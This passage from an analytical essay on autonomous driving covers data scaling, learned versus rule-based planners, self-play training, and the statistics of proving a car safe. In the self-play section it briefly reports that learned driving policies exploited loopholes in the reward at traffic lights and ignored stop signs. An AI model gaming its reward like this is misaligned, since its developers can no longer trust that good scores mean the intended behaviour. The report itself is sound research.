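Their network could also handle some combinations that were missing from its training data. They removed every example of passing an obstacle at highway speed, but kept examples of fast driving and slow passing. With 50,000 training examples, the network was clearly worse at the missing manoeuvre than at similar ones, but with 2 million the gap had closed. This supports Kendall's hope that a network trained on enough variety can handle new situations, at least when they combine familiar parts.

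Data selection can be automated. In *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026) divided a pool of driving clips by city and ran small trials to estimate how much each city's clips would help. For each city, they fitted the curve a(1 - e^(-n/τ)), where e is now the usual mathematical constant, n is the number of clips added, a is the most that the city's clips could contribute, and τ sets how soon the benefit levels off. The program then repeatedly added the clip with the largest expected gain. It chose first from Boston and Singapore, then from Pittsburgh when their value declined, and took nothing from Las Vegas until it had chosen about 2,500 of the 4,000 clips.

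The chosen clips gave the same driving score as a random sample about five times as large. In a second pool, which people had already filtered for difficult driving, 2,400 clips did as well as all 4,141. Picking the clips that the network was least certain about worked worse than picking at random.

Results like these reduce the advantage of a large fleet without removing it. A company that selects its training data well can match a careless rival with a fraction of the data, but it can only select rare scenes that its cars have recorded. It also has to know which scenes to look for, or have software that can identify them. The 23 types in ONE-Drive are human knowledge about driving, used to choose examples instead of being written into the car's code.

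Developers can also generate some of the data they lack. In *SimScale* (2025), adding simulated variations on recorded scenes improved a planner's score by about as much with 100,000 real scenes as with 10,000. In *OpenLongTail* (2026), further training on extra scenes cut a driving model's collision rate in simulated rare events from 59% to between 11% and zero, depending on the scenes added. Judging by the percentages, the test probably had fewer than twenty scenes. A car that crashed in one such scene out of ten would still have about a 15% chance of getting through 18 of them without a collision.

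Simulators that generate video may not need data from a huge fleet. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) reports that video models with up to 9 billion parameters kept following their scaling law when trained on a fixed 5,500 hours of recordings. Training on the same recordings again worked about as well as adding new ones. The experiment measured how well the models predicted video, and pedestrians in realistic-looking video can still behave unlike real ones.

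### Getting more out of each recording

In ordinary imitation learning, a network receives an image made of many thousands of numbers but is trained to predict only the few numbers that describe the driver's path. *DriveVLA-W0* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this might be why large driving networks stop improving. It compares networks trained to predict both the path and upcoming camera images with networks trained to predict only the path.

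The three training sets had 70,000, 700,000 and 70 million images. With one network design, going from 700,000 to 70 million images barely reduced the error of the version that learned only the path, from 1.54 metres to 1.48. The error of the version that also predicted images fell from 1.60 metres to 1.06. With a second design, the path-only version improved from 1.42 metres to 1.11, and predicting images brought only a little more improvement. At the largest scale, though, image prediction lowered the collision rate for both designs, by 20% and 16%. The test had only 100 scenes, which the researchers had chosen to be difficult.

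This result fits the bitter lesson most closely. Nobody has to label anything, because the next image is already in the recording, and the benefit was largest where there was the most data. The result also gives fleet owners a reason to keep ordinary video they might otherwise throw away.

Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, studied what a driving network learns as its training data grows. They trained an imitation network on up to 80,000 short scenes from Waymo's public collection. In simulation, its driving improved little beyond about 20,000 scenes. They then used probes, which are simple programs that estimate a particular fact from a network's internal numbers, to predict where another car would be in one to four seconds. If a probe can predict this better from the internal numbers than from the original input, the network has probably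 learned something about predicting traffic.

With more data, the network learned to disregard distant cars. But among nearby cars, it gave about as much weight to those driving away as to those getting closer. Before a collision, the dangerous car stood out clearly only in the last second, but a car travelling at 30 mph needs about 1.7 seconds of hard braking to stop.

The self-driving car also left the road more often when the researchers deleted the other cars from some scenes, even though this should have made driving easier. It had apparently learned to use the surrounding traffic to tell where the road went. The effect weakened with more data but didn't disappear.

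In another test, the researchers changed the network's internal numbers to alter or correct its prediction about a nearby car. The planned path changed in 36 of 59 cases, and correcting a wrong prediction often led to a safer plan. So the planning part of the network could often use a correct prediction of danger, but the network made that prediction too late. A network trained by trial and error in the simulator crashed much less often, but it also seemed to detect the other car mainly in the last second.

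The average driving scores alone would not have revealed that this network noticed danger late. The experiment is weaker evidence about fleet data, because its 80,000 scenes add up to about 200 hours, less than a two-thousandth of what Baniodeh and colleagues used, and include no traffic lights. A larger network with more near misses to learn from might notice danger earlier.

### Crashes too rare to move the average

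None of these experiments measured how often a car seriously injures someone on a real road, and none was large enough to do so. Suppose one example in a million shows a child stepping out from behind a car, and the network's predicted path is wrong by 10 metres each time. These cases would add only 0.01 mm to the average error. NVIDIA's network has an average error of 91 cm, so handling every such case perfectly would not noticeably change its score, and a 1% improvement, about 9 mm, could come entirely from other cases.

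Closed-loop tests record the collision only if they include the scene where it happens. NVIDIA used two scenes, Zheng and colleagues 100, and Holtz and colleagues 220. At Mobileye's target of one failure in 10 million hours, a simulator would have to run about 1.2 billion ordinary 30-second scenes to produce one failure on average. Difficult scenes produce failures much sooner, but to turn the result into a crash rate, engineers also need to know how often each kind of scene occurs on the road and whether the simulated people in it behave like real ones.

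Serious crashes may fall along the same curve as average error. They could also fall faster, if a network that handles ordinary traffic better also responds better to a child in the road, or level off much earlier, if the rare cases have little in common with the rest. Baniodeh and colleagues, who had the most data, say their range of computing budgets was too narrow to establish a scaling law even for failures in simulation.

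## Experiments that compare learned and hand-written planners

The scaling experiments compared learned planners with one another. To compare learned planners with hand-written ones, researchers have to give both the same roads, traffic and information. Many use nuPlan, a simulator based on 1,300 hours of recorded driving.

A nuPlan test starts from a recorded scene and lasts 15 seconds. The simulator gives the planner a detailed map and the exact position and speed of every road user, so the planner doesn't have to interpret camera images. In one version, the traffic repeats its recorded movements whatever the planner's car does. In the other, the surrounding cars follow a simple rule for keeping their distance. Scores run from 0 to 100 and depend on progress, comfort, speed and safety margins. A car that causes a crash or leaves the road usually scores zero for that scene.

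### The 2023 contest

A planner that drove entirely by hand-written rules won the 2023 nuPlan contest against 24 other teams. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, explained how it worked. They started from the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula more than twenty years old for following the car ahead:

acceleration = a·(1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²)

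Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the car ahead, and s* the gap that engineers consider safe. Engineers also choose a, the normal acceleration, and δ, which sets how the acceleration decreases near the target speed. With a = 1 m/s² and δ = 4, a car at half its target speed on a clear road accelerates at 0.94 m/s². At the same speed, if the gap shrinks to half of s*, it brakes at about 3.1 m/s².

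The formula only controls speed and needs a single target. The new planner, PDM-Closed, tries several options:

1. It finds the lanes that lead along the route and takes their centre line as its path.
2. It assumes that every other road user will keep the same speed and direction for eight seconds.
3. It draws up 15 proposals by combining five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, with three positions: on the centre line, a metre to the left and a metre to the right.
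4. It simulates how the car would really move over the next four seconds if it tried to follow each proposal.
5. It scores the results by rules for safety, progress and comfort, and picks the best. If even that one would lead to a collision within two seconds, the car makes an emergency stop.

PDM-Closed scored 93 with replayed traffic and 92 with reacting traffic. The best of the three established learned planners in the comparison scored 73 and 72, a little below the bare formula's 76 and 77.

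Learned planners did better in open loop. The highest open-loop score, 86, came from a small network that received only the lane's centre line and the car's own recent motion, with no information about other cars. In closed loop it scored 50 and 54. Because the contest also counted open-loop scores, Dauner and colleagues added a network to their entry. They let it adjust only the part of the path more than two seconds ahead, which the simulated car's controller ignored. When they let the network adjust the whole path, the score with reacting traffic fell from 92 to 58.

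PDM-Closed scored well on nuPlan partly because of how the benchmark is designed. The planner's scoring rules closely resemble nuPlan's own, and it never changes lanes, which nuPlan rarely punishes. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025) reports that it scored 43 on interPlan, a set of 80 harder scenes that also scores lane changes, compared with 93 on nuPlan. Even with perfect knowledge of where the other cars would go, it scored only 47 on interPlan. nuPlan's reactive traffic also follows the formula that PDM-Closed is built on. When *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced that traffic with more lifelike drivers, rule-based planners scored lower.

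### Learned planners overtake it

The table shows how planners have done on nuPlan since then. Each pair of scores gives replayed traffic first and reacting traffic second.

| Planner | Method | 1,118 standard scenes | 272 hard scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (2023) | Rules | 92.8 / 92.1 | 65.1 / 75.2 |
| PlanTF (2024) | Imitation | 84.3 / 77.0 | 69.7 / 61.6 |
| Diffusion Planner (2025) | Imitation | 89.9 / 82.8 | 76.0 / 69.2 |
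| The same, refined by rules | Imitation and rules | 94.3 / 92.9 | 78.9 / 82.0 |
| Lattice planner (2026) | Rules | 90.0 / 90.4 | 75.3 / 79.3 |
| DriveRL (2026) | Reinforcement learning | 95.2 / 94.3 | 90.0 / 89.2 |

Imitation learning narrowed but did not close the gap on the standard scenes. Adding rules to the Diffusion Planner raised its score with reacting traffic by 10 points on the standard scenes and 13 on the hard ones, which is good evidence for combining learning and rules. But DriveRL did even better without any rule-based correction of its path.

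*DriveZero* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a report from the electric-car division of the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes DriveRL. Its policy, the network that turns what the car observes into an action, started with random settings and was not trained to copy human drivers. It trained for about 21 hours on 96 graphics processors (GPUs), in simulated worlds that started from 922,703 recorded scenes. In a further test, the software simulated the next few steps for up to 64 alternative actions at each moment and switched only if one looked clearly better. This raised the average score over six tests from 93.0 to 93.6, so both of Sutton's general methods, learning and search, helped.

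The hard scenes exaggerate DriveRL's lead. *Flow Matching-Based Autonomous Driving Planning with Advanced Interactive Behavior Modeling* (2025) explains that these are the scenes where PDM-Closed did worst, so any planner with different weaknesses will look good by comparison. On 261 randomly chosen scenes, DriveRL led by only three or four points. DriveRL had also trained on both kinds of traffic that nuPlan uses in its tests.

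Small differences between nuPlan scores mean little. Xiaomi's report gives CaRL, another reinforcement-learning planner, a score of 93.1 when other traffic reacts to it, while a paper published two months later gives it 90.6. The 1,118 standard scenes total less than five hours of driving, so even a perfect score would be almost no evidence about rare crashes.

Hand-written planners have also improved. *RAD-LAD* (2026) describes a rule-based planner that clearly beats PDM-Closed, partly because it can change its route as it drives.

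### Swapping the planner inside a learned system

nuPlan gives every planner the exact position of everything, so it doesn't show whether hand-written rules work without perfect information. In *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026), Andreas Look of Coburg University tested this with UniAD, an end-to-end research model from 2023 that still produces readable lists of objects and maps of the road. He left UniAD's perception unchanged and replaced only its planner, trying 16 textbook planners in HUGSIM, a simulator that recreates real drives in realistic images and adds other cars.

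UniAD's own planner scored 32.0 out of 100. Nine of the textbook planners did better and seven did worse. The best scored 41.8. It first searched for a path around stationary objects with hybrid A*, a method that Waymo's Dolgov and three colleagues published in 2010. It then adjusted steering and speed over the next three seconds, checking at each step where the other cars would probably be.

In 80 scenes with a stationary car, UniAD's learned planner hit the car 31 times and the best textbook planner hit it 13 times. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs altogether. In 31 of these, the textbook planner finished the route using the same perception, so the fault must have been in the learned planner.

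The textbook planner had no advantage when other cars steered straight at it, because it relied on UniAD's forecasts, which didn't predict the turn. Its score also benefited because HUGSIM doesn't penalise driving in the oncoming lane. UniAD is also no longer a strong baseline, since a newer learned model, WA-JEPA, scored 44.9 on the same scenes. The experiment therefore shows that end-to-end training doesn't guarantee a better planner, but not that rules would beat the best learned systems of 2026.

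### Learning by driving among copies

DriveRL trained mostly among cars that replayed recordings or followed a formula. In self-play, every car in the simulator instead runs a copy of the policy being trained. At first the copies leave their lanes and crash, but all the cars drive better as the policy improves.

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) applied this method at Apple in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. Their simulator, GigaFlow, ran 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. The policy drove 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one machine with eight GPUs. At the stated price of less than $5 per million km, the whole run cost under $8,000. Training used eight artificial maps and no recordings of human driving.

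The reward had nine terms. A car gained reward for reaching its destinations, keeping to its lane and making progress. It lost reward for collisions, leaving the road, harsh acceleration, reversing, crossing the stop line at a red light and taking too long. The weights varied from car to car, so some drove cautiously, others ran red lights and a few drove against the traffic. The researchers also made some cars briefly unable to detect others and some brake suddenly for no reason. The policy had to cope with all of them because its inputs didn't identify what kind of driver each of the other cars was.

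Without any training on nuPlan, the policy scored 93.8 when other traffic reacted to the car, compared with 92.1 for PDM-Closed. It also beat the previous best results on the CARLA and Waymax benchmarks. In nuPlan's 1,118 scenes it had 15 collisions, and the researchers blamed none on the policy. Nine came from faulty starting positions or sensor errors, four from pedestrians who walked into the car, and two from other drivers who ran red lights.

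The three benchmarks define good driving differently. CARLA penalizes running a red light almost as heavily as hitting a car, while nuPlan does not penalize it and strongly rewards progress. A policy that does well on both is more convincing than one designed for a single scoring system.

In a longer simulation, GigaFlow's cars averaged 17.5 years and more than 3 million km between incidents. American drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash, according to the paper. But the researchers had set every simulated car to put safety first, and every car ran the same policy, so the result measures how well the policy drives among cautious copies of itself.

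### When the other drivers are people

A policy can learn to drive well among copies of itself and still clash with human drivers. If the reward covers only reaching a destination safely, cars may learn to drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road, because the copies will adapt. Apple's researchers addressed this with the nine reward terms. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) added a small amount of human driving data to a much simpler reward. That reward gave one point for arriving and minus one for a collision or leaving the road.

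The researchers first trained a small network to copy 30 minutes of driving from Waymo's public recordings. They then trained a second policy by self-play for the equivalent of about 60 years, penalizing it for actions to which the first network assigned low probability. They tested the second policy in 10,000 new scenes among replayed human traffic.

| Training | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
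|---|---|---|
| Imitation, 30 minutes of driving | 12.5% | 16.8% |
| Imitation, 52 days of driving | 1.6% | 1.1% |
| Self-play alone | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with 30 minutes of driving | 0.7% | 1.4% |

Using half an hour of human driving cut at-fault collisions by two thirds. The resulting rate was less than half that of a planner that had copied 52 days of human driving. But the car also left the road more often, so the share of scenes it completed without any collision or road departure barely changed, from 96.7% to 96.8%. With 30 hours of human driving, that share rose to 97.6%.

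The policy was also much safer among its copies than among replayed human drivers. With 30 minutes of human data, it had a collision of some kind in 0.2% of scenes when copies drove the other cars and in 2.0% when the other cars were replayed. Some of those extra collisions were unavoidable, since a replayed car can't brake to avoid a crash, but the tenfold difference is still a good reason not to treat GigaFlow's 17.5 years as a forecast for real roads.

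### From simulated boxes to camera images

GigaFlow's policy receives the positions of nearby road users as numbers. A real car must estimate them from its sensors, and generating realistic images for billions of training steps would be extremely slow. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues found a way around this in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (June 2026).

The researchers first trained a "teacher" policy by self-play, giving it exact positions as input. Then they trained a "student" network on images of a simulated world in which cars and people are plain boxes. The student drove all the cars, and at each moment the teacher provided the action it would have taken in that situation, so the student learned how to recover from its own mistakes. Finally, they retrained only the perception part, using real photographs paired with box drawings of the same scenes.

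In the box world, a student trained by ordinary copying stopped improving after about 100 million steps, while the self-play student kept improving. In HUGSIM's realistic images, self-play raised a simple planner's score to 33.2, from 20.7 for the same design trained on human driving. A stronger planner gained less, rising from 35.7 to 38.5.

In the most hostile scenes, the stronger planner did worse after self-play, scoring 21.6 instead of 32.5. The version trained on human driving tended to drive fast and so escaped cars that were trying to hit it, while the self-play version gave way and often got stuck. Across all types of scene, however, the self-play version's average speed when it crashed was 1.95 metres per second, compared with 5.27 for the other version. A score that counts collisions and progress but not impact speed can therefore rank the more dangerous planner higher.

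Xiaomi's *DriveZero* uses DriveRL as the teacher for a camera-based student, and one of its experiments compares DriveRL's paths with recorded human paths as training data. A student that learned from the human paths scored 93.9 on another benchmark, NAVSIM. When DriveRL's paths replaced the human ones in the same scenes, the score fell to 93.6. It rose to 94.4 only when the researchers also had DriveRL plan paths to other destinations, which a recording can't provide.

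### Could computation replace the fleet?

Apple's single machine produced about 1,000 years of simulated driving a day, twice what Elluswamy says Tesla's customers drive. If any kind of driving experience were good enough, a rival could match the world's largest fleet for a few thousand dollars. The bitter lesson would then suggest that computing power matters more than fleet size.

But people had to design the simulator and the reward. For example, GigaFlow's training counts early rewards more than late ones, so a long red light would have given the policy an incentive to drive through. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore limited red lights to ten seconds in training. They also spent many rounds looking for bugs, because once real driving errors had become rare, flaws such as gaps of under a millimetre between lanes caused many of the remaining failures.

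A team that wants to deploy a self-play policy in Tartu, Estonia, built on GigaFlow's ideas but fell short of its results. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports that the team's cars exploited loopholes in the reward at traffic lights, ignored stop signs and relied too much on other cars to cooperate. The human knowledge that would go into a hand-written planner went into the reward and the simulator instead.

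A simulator can also leave out what makes a situation dangerous. GigaFlow doesn't model one object hiding another. In a situation like the one in Santa Monica, its policy would probably have received the girl's position while she was still behind the SUV, so it would have had no incentive to learn to slow down for a child it couldn't see. GigaFlow's pedestrians are also small vehicles that steer like cars, start on the road and lose reward for leaving it. In CARLA, pedestrians and cyclists who darted out from the pavement caused 20% of the policy's recorded failures. The researchers attribute these to the benchmark, since the simulated people don't react when the car tries to avoid them. That is fair for some of the crashes, but slowing down near parked cars would prevent others. *SHRED* (2026) has since trained pedestrians and cyclists with their own ways of moving.

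Most of the later projects also use recordings, even when they don't copy human drivers. Cornelisse's team took its roads, starting positions and destinations from Waymo's data, so the "30 minutes" covers only the driving that the network copied. Rowe's team and Xiaomi took their scenes from nuPlan. The student networks also need real images. Rowe's team points out that its box world has no debris, unusual obstacles or bad weather.

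None of this requires a fleet of Tesla's size, though. Tesla's customers together drive 1,300 hours, the size of the nuPlan dataset, in about 26 seconds. A company may need only a modest set of recordings to learn ordinary traffic, and could then use computation to generate many variations. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) adapts a policy to a new city by self-play on that city's map, which would remove another use for local recordings. A large fleet would still help a company find rare scenes and record how they look to a camera. The experiments therefore weaken the case for a large fleet considerably in planning, but much less in perception.

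These experiments don't show how safe any of the planners would be on the road. Xiaomi trained DriveRL further by self-play on the company's own recorded scenes, then put it in a small number of real cars. Xiaomi's report describes a demonstration on a crowded city street but doesn't give the distance driven or the rate of interventions or crashes.

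## How many miles it takes to prove a car safe

Simulators can't yet establish how often a car will kill someone on a real road. The alternative is to drive the car on real roads and count deaths, which takes a lot of driving because deaths are rare per mile even when humans drive.

Suppose a car fails at a rate of r per mile, where a failure is whatever event we decide to count, and that what happens in one mile doesn't affect the next. The chance of driving n miles without a failure is then

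(1 − r)^n ≈ e^(−rn)

A clean record is convincing if a car with failure rate r would have been unlikely to produce it. The usual standard, 95% confidence, allows that chance to be at most 5%. Setting e^(−rn) to 0.05 gives rn = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so

n ≈ 3/r

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the American research institute RAND, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. In 2013, there were 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in the US, so the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

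The number of miles needed depends on the level of confidence required. Reaching 50% confidence, which carmakers sometimes accept for single components, takes 64 million miles, while 99% takes 422 million. The number also depends on how well people drive. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American death rate for 2022 at 1.34 per 100 million miles, which reduces the distance needed to 224 million miles.

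A car that kills r people per mile will, on average, kill three people in 3/r miles. Running this test on public roads therefore exposes the public to the risk it is meant to measure.

In July 2026 Tesla's AI chief reported more than 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). Applying the formula to that record rules out, with 95% confidence, a rate above one notable incident per 127,000 miles. American drivers average one reported crash per 526,000 miles, so if a "notable incident" means a reported crash, an average human driver would have about an even chance of matching Tesla's record.

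### Showing that a car is better

The 275 million miles are a minimum, because they are enough only if nobody dies. Even then, they show only that the car is no worse than human drivers, and proving a modest improvement takes far more driving.

Suppose a car's true death rate is 20% below the human one. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the car about 43. But a count of 43 typically varies by 6 or 7 through luck alone, so a gap of 11 only just meets the 95% standard. Even then, a car that really is 20% safer has only a 50% chance of passing. Kalra and Paddock give a formula that includes this chance:

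n = r · ((1.645 + 0.842) / (h − r))²

Here h is the human death rate and r is the car's. The 1.645 comes from requiring 95% confidence, and the 0.842 from giving the better car an 80% chance of passing. The result is about 11 billion miles, or 518 years for the hundred cars. Because the gap between the rates is squared, halving it roughly quadruples the distance, and proving a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles.

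A large improvement takes far fewer miles to detect. If the car's death rate were 80% lower, it would have an 87% chance of passing by having no more than two deaths in about 580 million miles.

Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so they need fewer miles:

| What the miles have to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
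|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if there are no failures at all | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's rate to within 20%, if it is about the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| An improvement of 20%, with an 80% chance of passing | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Waymo's well over 200 million driverless miles exceed every figure in the injury and crash columns but fall far short of the billions in the deaths column. A low injury rate suggests a low death rate too, but doesn't prove it, because a fault that appears only at high speed could add many deaths to the total but few injuries.

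The human rates are uncertain as well. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that about half of crashes go unreported, so a company that reports every scrape can look worse than it is. The human rates also change over time. The American death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, before rising again.

### Telling a rare failure from none

Mobileye researchers Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proved a related limit in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They compared a system that fails with a small probability p in each trial with one that never fails. If engineers run 1/p trials of each, the faulty system has a (1 − p)^(1/p) chance of passing them all. This chance is about 37% for small p, and the paper proves that it is at least 13.5% whenever p is below 0.1. If the faulty system does pass every trial, its results are identical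 to those of the system that never fails, so no analysis of the results can tell the two apart.

More trials do help, although the limit rules out shortcuts in the analysis. After 3/p trials, the faulty system has a 5% chance of a clean record, as in RAND's calculation, and after 5/p trials the chance is below 1%.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye assumed one death per million hours of human driving and an average speed of 30 mph, so 1/p is 30 million miles. RAND's figure is nine times larger because RAND used a death rate per mile about a third as high and required 3/p miles. The Mobileye researchers think the public will expect self-driving cars to be a thousand times safer than people, which raises the distance to 30 billion miles, or about 90 billion for 95% confidence. They use these numbers to argue for Mobileye's formal safety rules, so they have a reason to stress the limits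 of mileage as evidence, but the proof doesn't depend on those rules.

### Evidence from before the first mile

These calculations ignore everything engineers know about how the car works. Other fields use such knowledge. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) points out that confidence in a new skyscraper comes from analysing the forces on it, because each design is unique and a large sample can't be tested.

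Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) estimated how many miles of testing such knowledge could replace in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. They used Bayesian statistics, which starts with a prior belief and updates it as evidence arrives. This normally requires a probability for every possible death rate, and nobody could justify so many numbers. They instead required one main belief, such as 90% confidence that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, and assumed the worst about the rest. While there are no deaths, the worst case is that the remaining 10% of the probability falls on the car being only slightly more dangerous than human drivers, because a very dangerous car would soon cause a death.

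A confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1 that the car is as safe as intended. To reach 95%, the odds have to rise to 19 to 1, or by a factor of about 2.1. Driving n miles without a death multiplies the odds by

e^((h − g)n)

where h is the human death rate and g is the goal, a hundredth of h. The factor reaches 2.1 after 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's figure.

With only 10% prior confidence, the odds start at 1 to 9 and have to grow by a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles. A prior close to 50% requires about the same number of miles as RAND's method, and a lower prior requires more.

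By the same method, a company with 90% prior confidence would need about 1.6 billion miles to support its claim if there had been one death, compared with 69 million if there had been none. RAND's kind of test would need 435 million miles with one death. The first figure is so high because "at least a hundred times safer" includes cars that almost never kill anyone, and even one death would be extremely unlikely for such a car. Zhao and colleagues set the best achievable rate at one death in a million billion miles. Setting it at one in 10 billion reduces the 1.6 billion miles to about 500 million. So once there has been a death, the required mileage depends heavily on an assumption that nobody can check.

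Zhao and colleagues suggest basing prior confidence on a simple backup system that can stop the car safely and that engineers can verify by conventional methods, without relying on machine learning. In their example, raising prior confidence from 10% to 90% reduces the driving needed by about 400 million miles, which is a strong argument for such systems if the evidence for them is good. But a company that assumed 95% confidence beforehand, without good evidence, would not need to drive at all. Zhao and colleagues say no one has yet solved the problem of justifying prior beliefs as strong as self-driving cars would require.

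### When the software changes

Developers keep changing the software while they collect miles, and on a strict view each change makes the old miles worthless. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues write that after changing one line of planning code, a company would have to drive its 30 billion miles again, because the change might have introduced a new fault. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also counts only miles driven with the version being assessed. It says miles from earlier versions are especially poor evidence when the software is learned, because engineers can't explain what has changed inside the network.

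That seems too strict for a small change that engineers understand well. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, worked out a middle position, in which old miles count to the extent that one trusts the new version to be no worse. They began with the 69 million death-free miles that had brought the old version to 95% confidence, and calculated how many more the new one would need:

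| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further death-free miles |
|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

With 1% doubt that it is no worse than the old version, the new version needs 19 million miles. With 20% doubt, it needs more miles than the old one needed from scratch, because engineers started with 90% confidence in the old design. For the new one, they have only an 80% belief that it is no worse, and the old miles can't reduce the remaining 20% doubt. If engineers checked the new design as thoroughly as the old one and became 90% confident in it directly, 69 million miles would be enough again.

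A long trend of improvement doesn't solve this problem. Zhao, Robu and colleagues fitted several statistical models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements, the occasions when control passed from the software to the human test driver. According to the models that agreed best, the next disengagement would come after about 7,000 to 8,000 miles. This is useful for planning tests, but if the latest update had made the car much more dangerous, the predictions would not reflect it until the next failure.

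### When the city changes

A death rate or crash rate also depends on the roads where the company measured it. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) compared 648 crashes that Waymo reported in four cities between June 2025 and April 2026. The rate per million miles was 2.9 crashes in Phoenix, 7.0 in San Francisco, 7.2 in Los Angeles and 10.2 in Austin.

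The real differences may be smaller. Jang had to estimate each city's recent mileage from its share of all the miles Waymo had driven since the service began. This underestimates recent mileage in cities where the service has grown quickly, which makes their crash rates look too high.

Jang then used the four cities to forecast crash rates in places with no local record. For Miami, the 95% range ran from 0.05 to 11.3 crashes per million miles, a factor of about 250. For Denver, which resembles Phoenix and Austin, it ran from 0.2 to 3.9. The central estimates for Miami, Boston and Denver were all below the lowest rate in the four known cities, which is hard to believe, so the forecasts themselves deserve little trust. But the width of the ranges fairly reflects how little we can infer about a new city from data on four others.

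Even a change of season weakens old evidence. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, considered a car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. They assumed 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous, because difficult situations make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. In their example, 1,000 winter situations without a failure were worth only about 120 summer ones. More winter evidence helped less and less, because it couldn't remove the doubt about whether summer was more dangerous.

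### When a human is ready to brake

Supervised miles measure the safety of the software and the supervising driver together. Suppose the software makes potentially fatal errors at a rate of s per mile, and the driver fails to correct a share m of them. The death rate from these errors is s × m. A long record without deaths puts an upper limit on that product but leaves s unknown. If drivers correct 99 errors in 100, then 275 million supervised miles without a death are compatible with software that would kill people at a hundred times the human rate if it drove alone.

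The value of m also changes. Zhao, Robu and colleagues expect drivers to trust the software more as it improves, pay less attention, and so become worse at taking over. The supervised death rate could therefore rise while the software improves, or stay level while it improves a great deal.

Counting interventions instead of deaths gives far more data, but each intervention prevents engineers from seeing what the software would have done alone. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) discusses this problem for an automatic safety monitor, and the same problem arises when a person intervenes. Engineers have to use the recording to estimate what would have happened, including how other road users would have reacted, so the result depends on how they model those people.

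Salako and Muhammad also found that counting failures without separating false alarms from missed dangers can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when analysts try to use the counts cautiously. A bare count of driver takeovers has a similar defect because it combines takeovers by nervous drivers with those in real emergencies.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that a company can drive many miles without interventions by testing on quiet roads. They also doubt that the ratio of near misses to crashes stays the same in the rarest and hardest situations, which matter most here.

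### What a huge fleet changes

By late April 2026, Tesla's customers were driving about 29 million miles a day with its supervised software, according to Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026). At that pace, the fleet drives 275 million miles in under ten days and 11 billion in about a year, a distance that would take RAND's hundred cars 500 years.

For a supervised system, a fleet of this size removes much of the mileage problem. Its data can show within a reasonable time whether people using the software die less often than comparable drivers without it. Updates are also easier to handle, because the fleet takes only six days to drive the 170 million miles that a doubtful new version needed.

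But these miles would prove driverless safety only if nobody had been there to intervene. If drivers stepped in before every fatal error, counting each intervention as a death would give an upper limit on the software's own death rate. For that limit to match the human death rate, though, the entire fleet could have only about one intervention every three days, and drivers take over far more often than that for harmless reasons, such as a missed turn. Any useful estimate therefore has to exclude nearly all interventions as harmless, and its accuracy depends on the reconstructions engineers use to do so. Customers can also switch the software off before a junction they don't trust it to handle, which removes some of the hardest driving from the record.

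Tesla's driverless total is much smaller. Kothari reported 10 million miles in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* in December 2026, but said it was unclear whether they included supervised miles. Even if every mile were driverless and nobody had died, a car with the same death rate as human drivers would have a 90% chance of going that far without a death, and a car ten times more dangerous would have a 34% chance.

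### Learning a rare situation and measuring it

Carscoops reports that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, put the requirement at "roughly 10 billion miles of training data". Training data help the software learn, but the number of miles needed for that has no fixed relation to the number needed to show how often it still fails.

Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked car once every million miles. A fleet driving 29 million miles a day would record 29 such cases daily. In the ONE-Drive experiments, about 2,600 examples of one rare manoeuvre were enough to cut the prediction error by a quarter, and this fleet would collect that many in three months. Engineers can use each recording repeatedly, even if older software or a human was driving.

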